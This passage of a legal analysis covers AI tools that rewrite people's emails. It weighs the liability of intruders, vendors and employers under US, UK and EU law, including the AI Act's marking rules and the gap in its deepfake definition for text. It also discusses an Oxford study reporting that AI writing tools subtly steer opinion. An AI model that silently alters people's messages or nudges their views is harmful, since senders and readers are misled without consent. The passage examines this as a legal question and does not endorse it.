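Dana couldn't sue under section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it, though state consumer laws might give her a claim. Sam's position is weaker if he isn't a customer of the vendor. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly prohibits leaving out information that consumers need to decide about a product. It protects people who buy software for private use, but not an employee whose company chose it.

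### An attacker, a vendor and an employer

An intruder who alters Dana's email on its way to Sam has no permission from anyone, and in the UK could face up to ten years in prison under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act. Whether the new wording is harsher or kinder makes little difference. The EU's AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the European Commission says that criminal activity can't count as personal. Prosecutors would seldom need the Act's ban on manipulation, because the computer crime laws don't require proof that the rewording caused significant harm. Detecting the crime is the harder problem, because Dana and Sam may never find out about it.

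The vendor's legal position depends partly on where its software runs. If the software changes the email on Dana's computer before sending it, there may be no message in transit to intercept. Dana also installed the program, so the dispute would be over whether she had authorised it to change her emails. If the change happens on the vendor's server, interception law is more likely to apply, and a vague contract term might not amount to consent. In the Gmail case, the judge wasn't persuaded that users who had read Google's policies would have understood that it was scanning their email for advertising. Where the law requires Sam's consent, even a clear term in Dana's contract can't provide it. Dana's best claim is probably still under consumer law.

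Employers have the most legal freedom to alter messages. An employer usually controls the mail system, and the US Stored Communications Act exempts conduct authorised by the provider of the email service. The ePrivacy Directive mainly covers public networks and services, so it may not apply to a company's internal mail. Under the AI Act, the employer would be a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system. The software company would have to mark the text, or the employer would if it had built the tool itself. This duty would generally apply even to internal use, because the European Commission describes an exemption only for strictly technical material, which Dana's email probably isn't.

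Privacy law sets some limits on European employers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts hadn't properly protected an engineer's privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether his employer had warned him before monitoring his messages. The case was only about monitoring, but it would be odd if an employer had to warn staff before reading their messages and not before rewriting them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. An employee could argue that an email showing her name above words she never wrote is inaccurate data about her, though that argument seems untested.

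The AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers manipulated audio but not text. If a call centre uses software to make a real customer's voice sound calmer, the altered voice could qualify as a deepfake if staff take it for the genuine one, and the company might then have to tell them about the change. The same company could soften customers' emails without having to label them for the staff who read them.

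*AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes Sandra Wachter, senior author on the study of AI-edited posts, who called AI-mediated communication a subtle way of influencing opinions, "one the law has yet to catch up with". According to the article, the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act address problems such as discrimination and harmful content, but not subtle changes to people's wording. That is too strong now that the AI Act's marking rule covers some rewording. It also doesn't apply to intruders, whose conduct was a crime long before language models existed. But Wachter is largely right about the influence the study examined, in which a legitimate tool shifts millions of posts slightly in one direction. Readers can't see the marks the AI Act requires, and any one reader would find it very hard to show significant harm.
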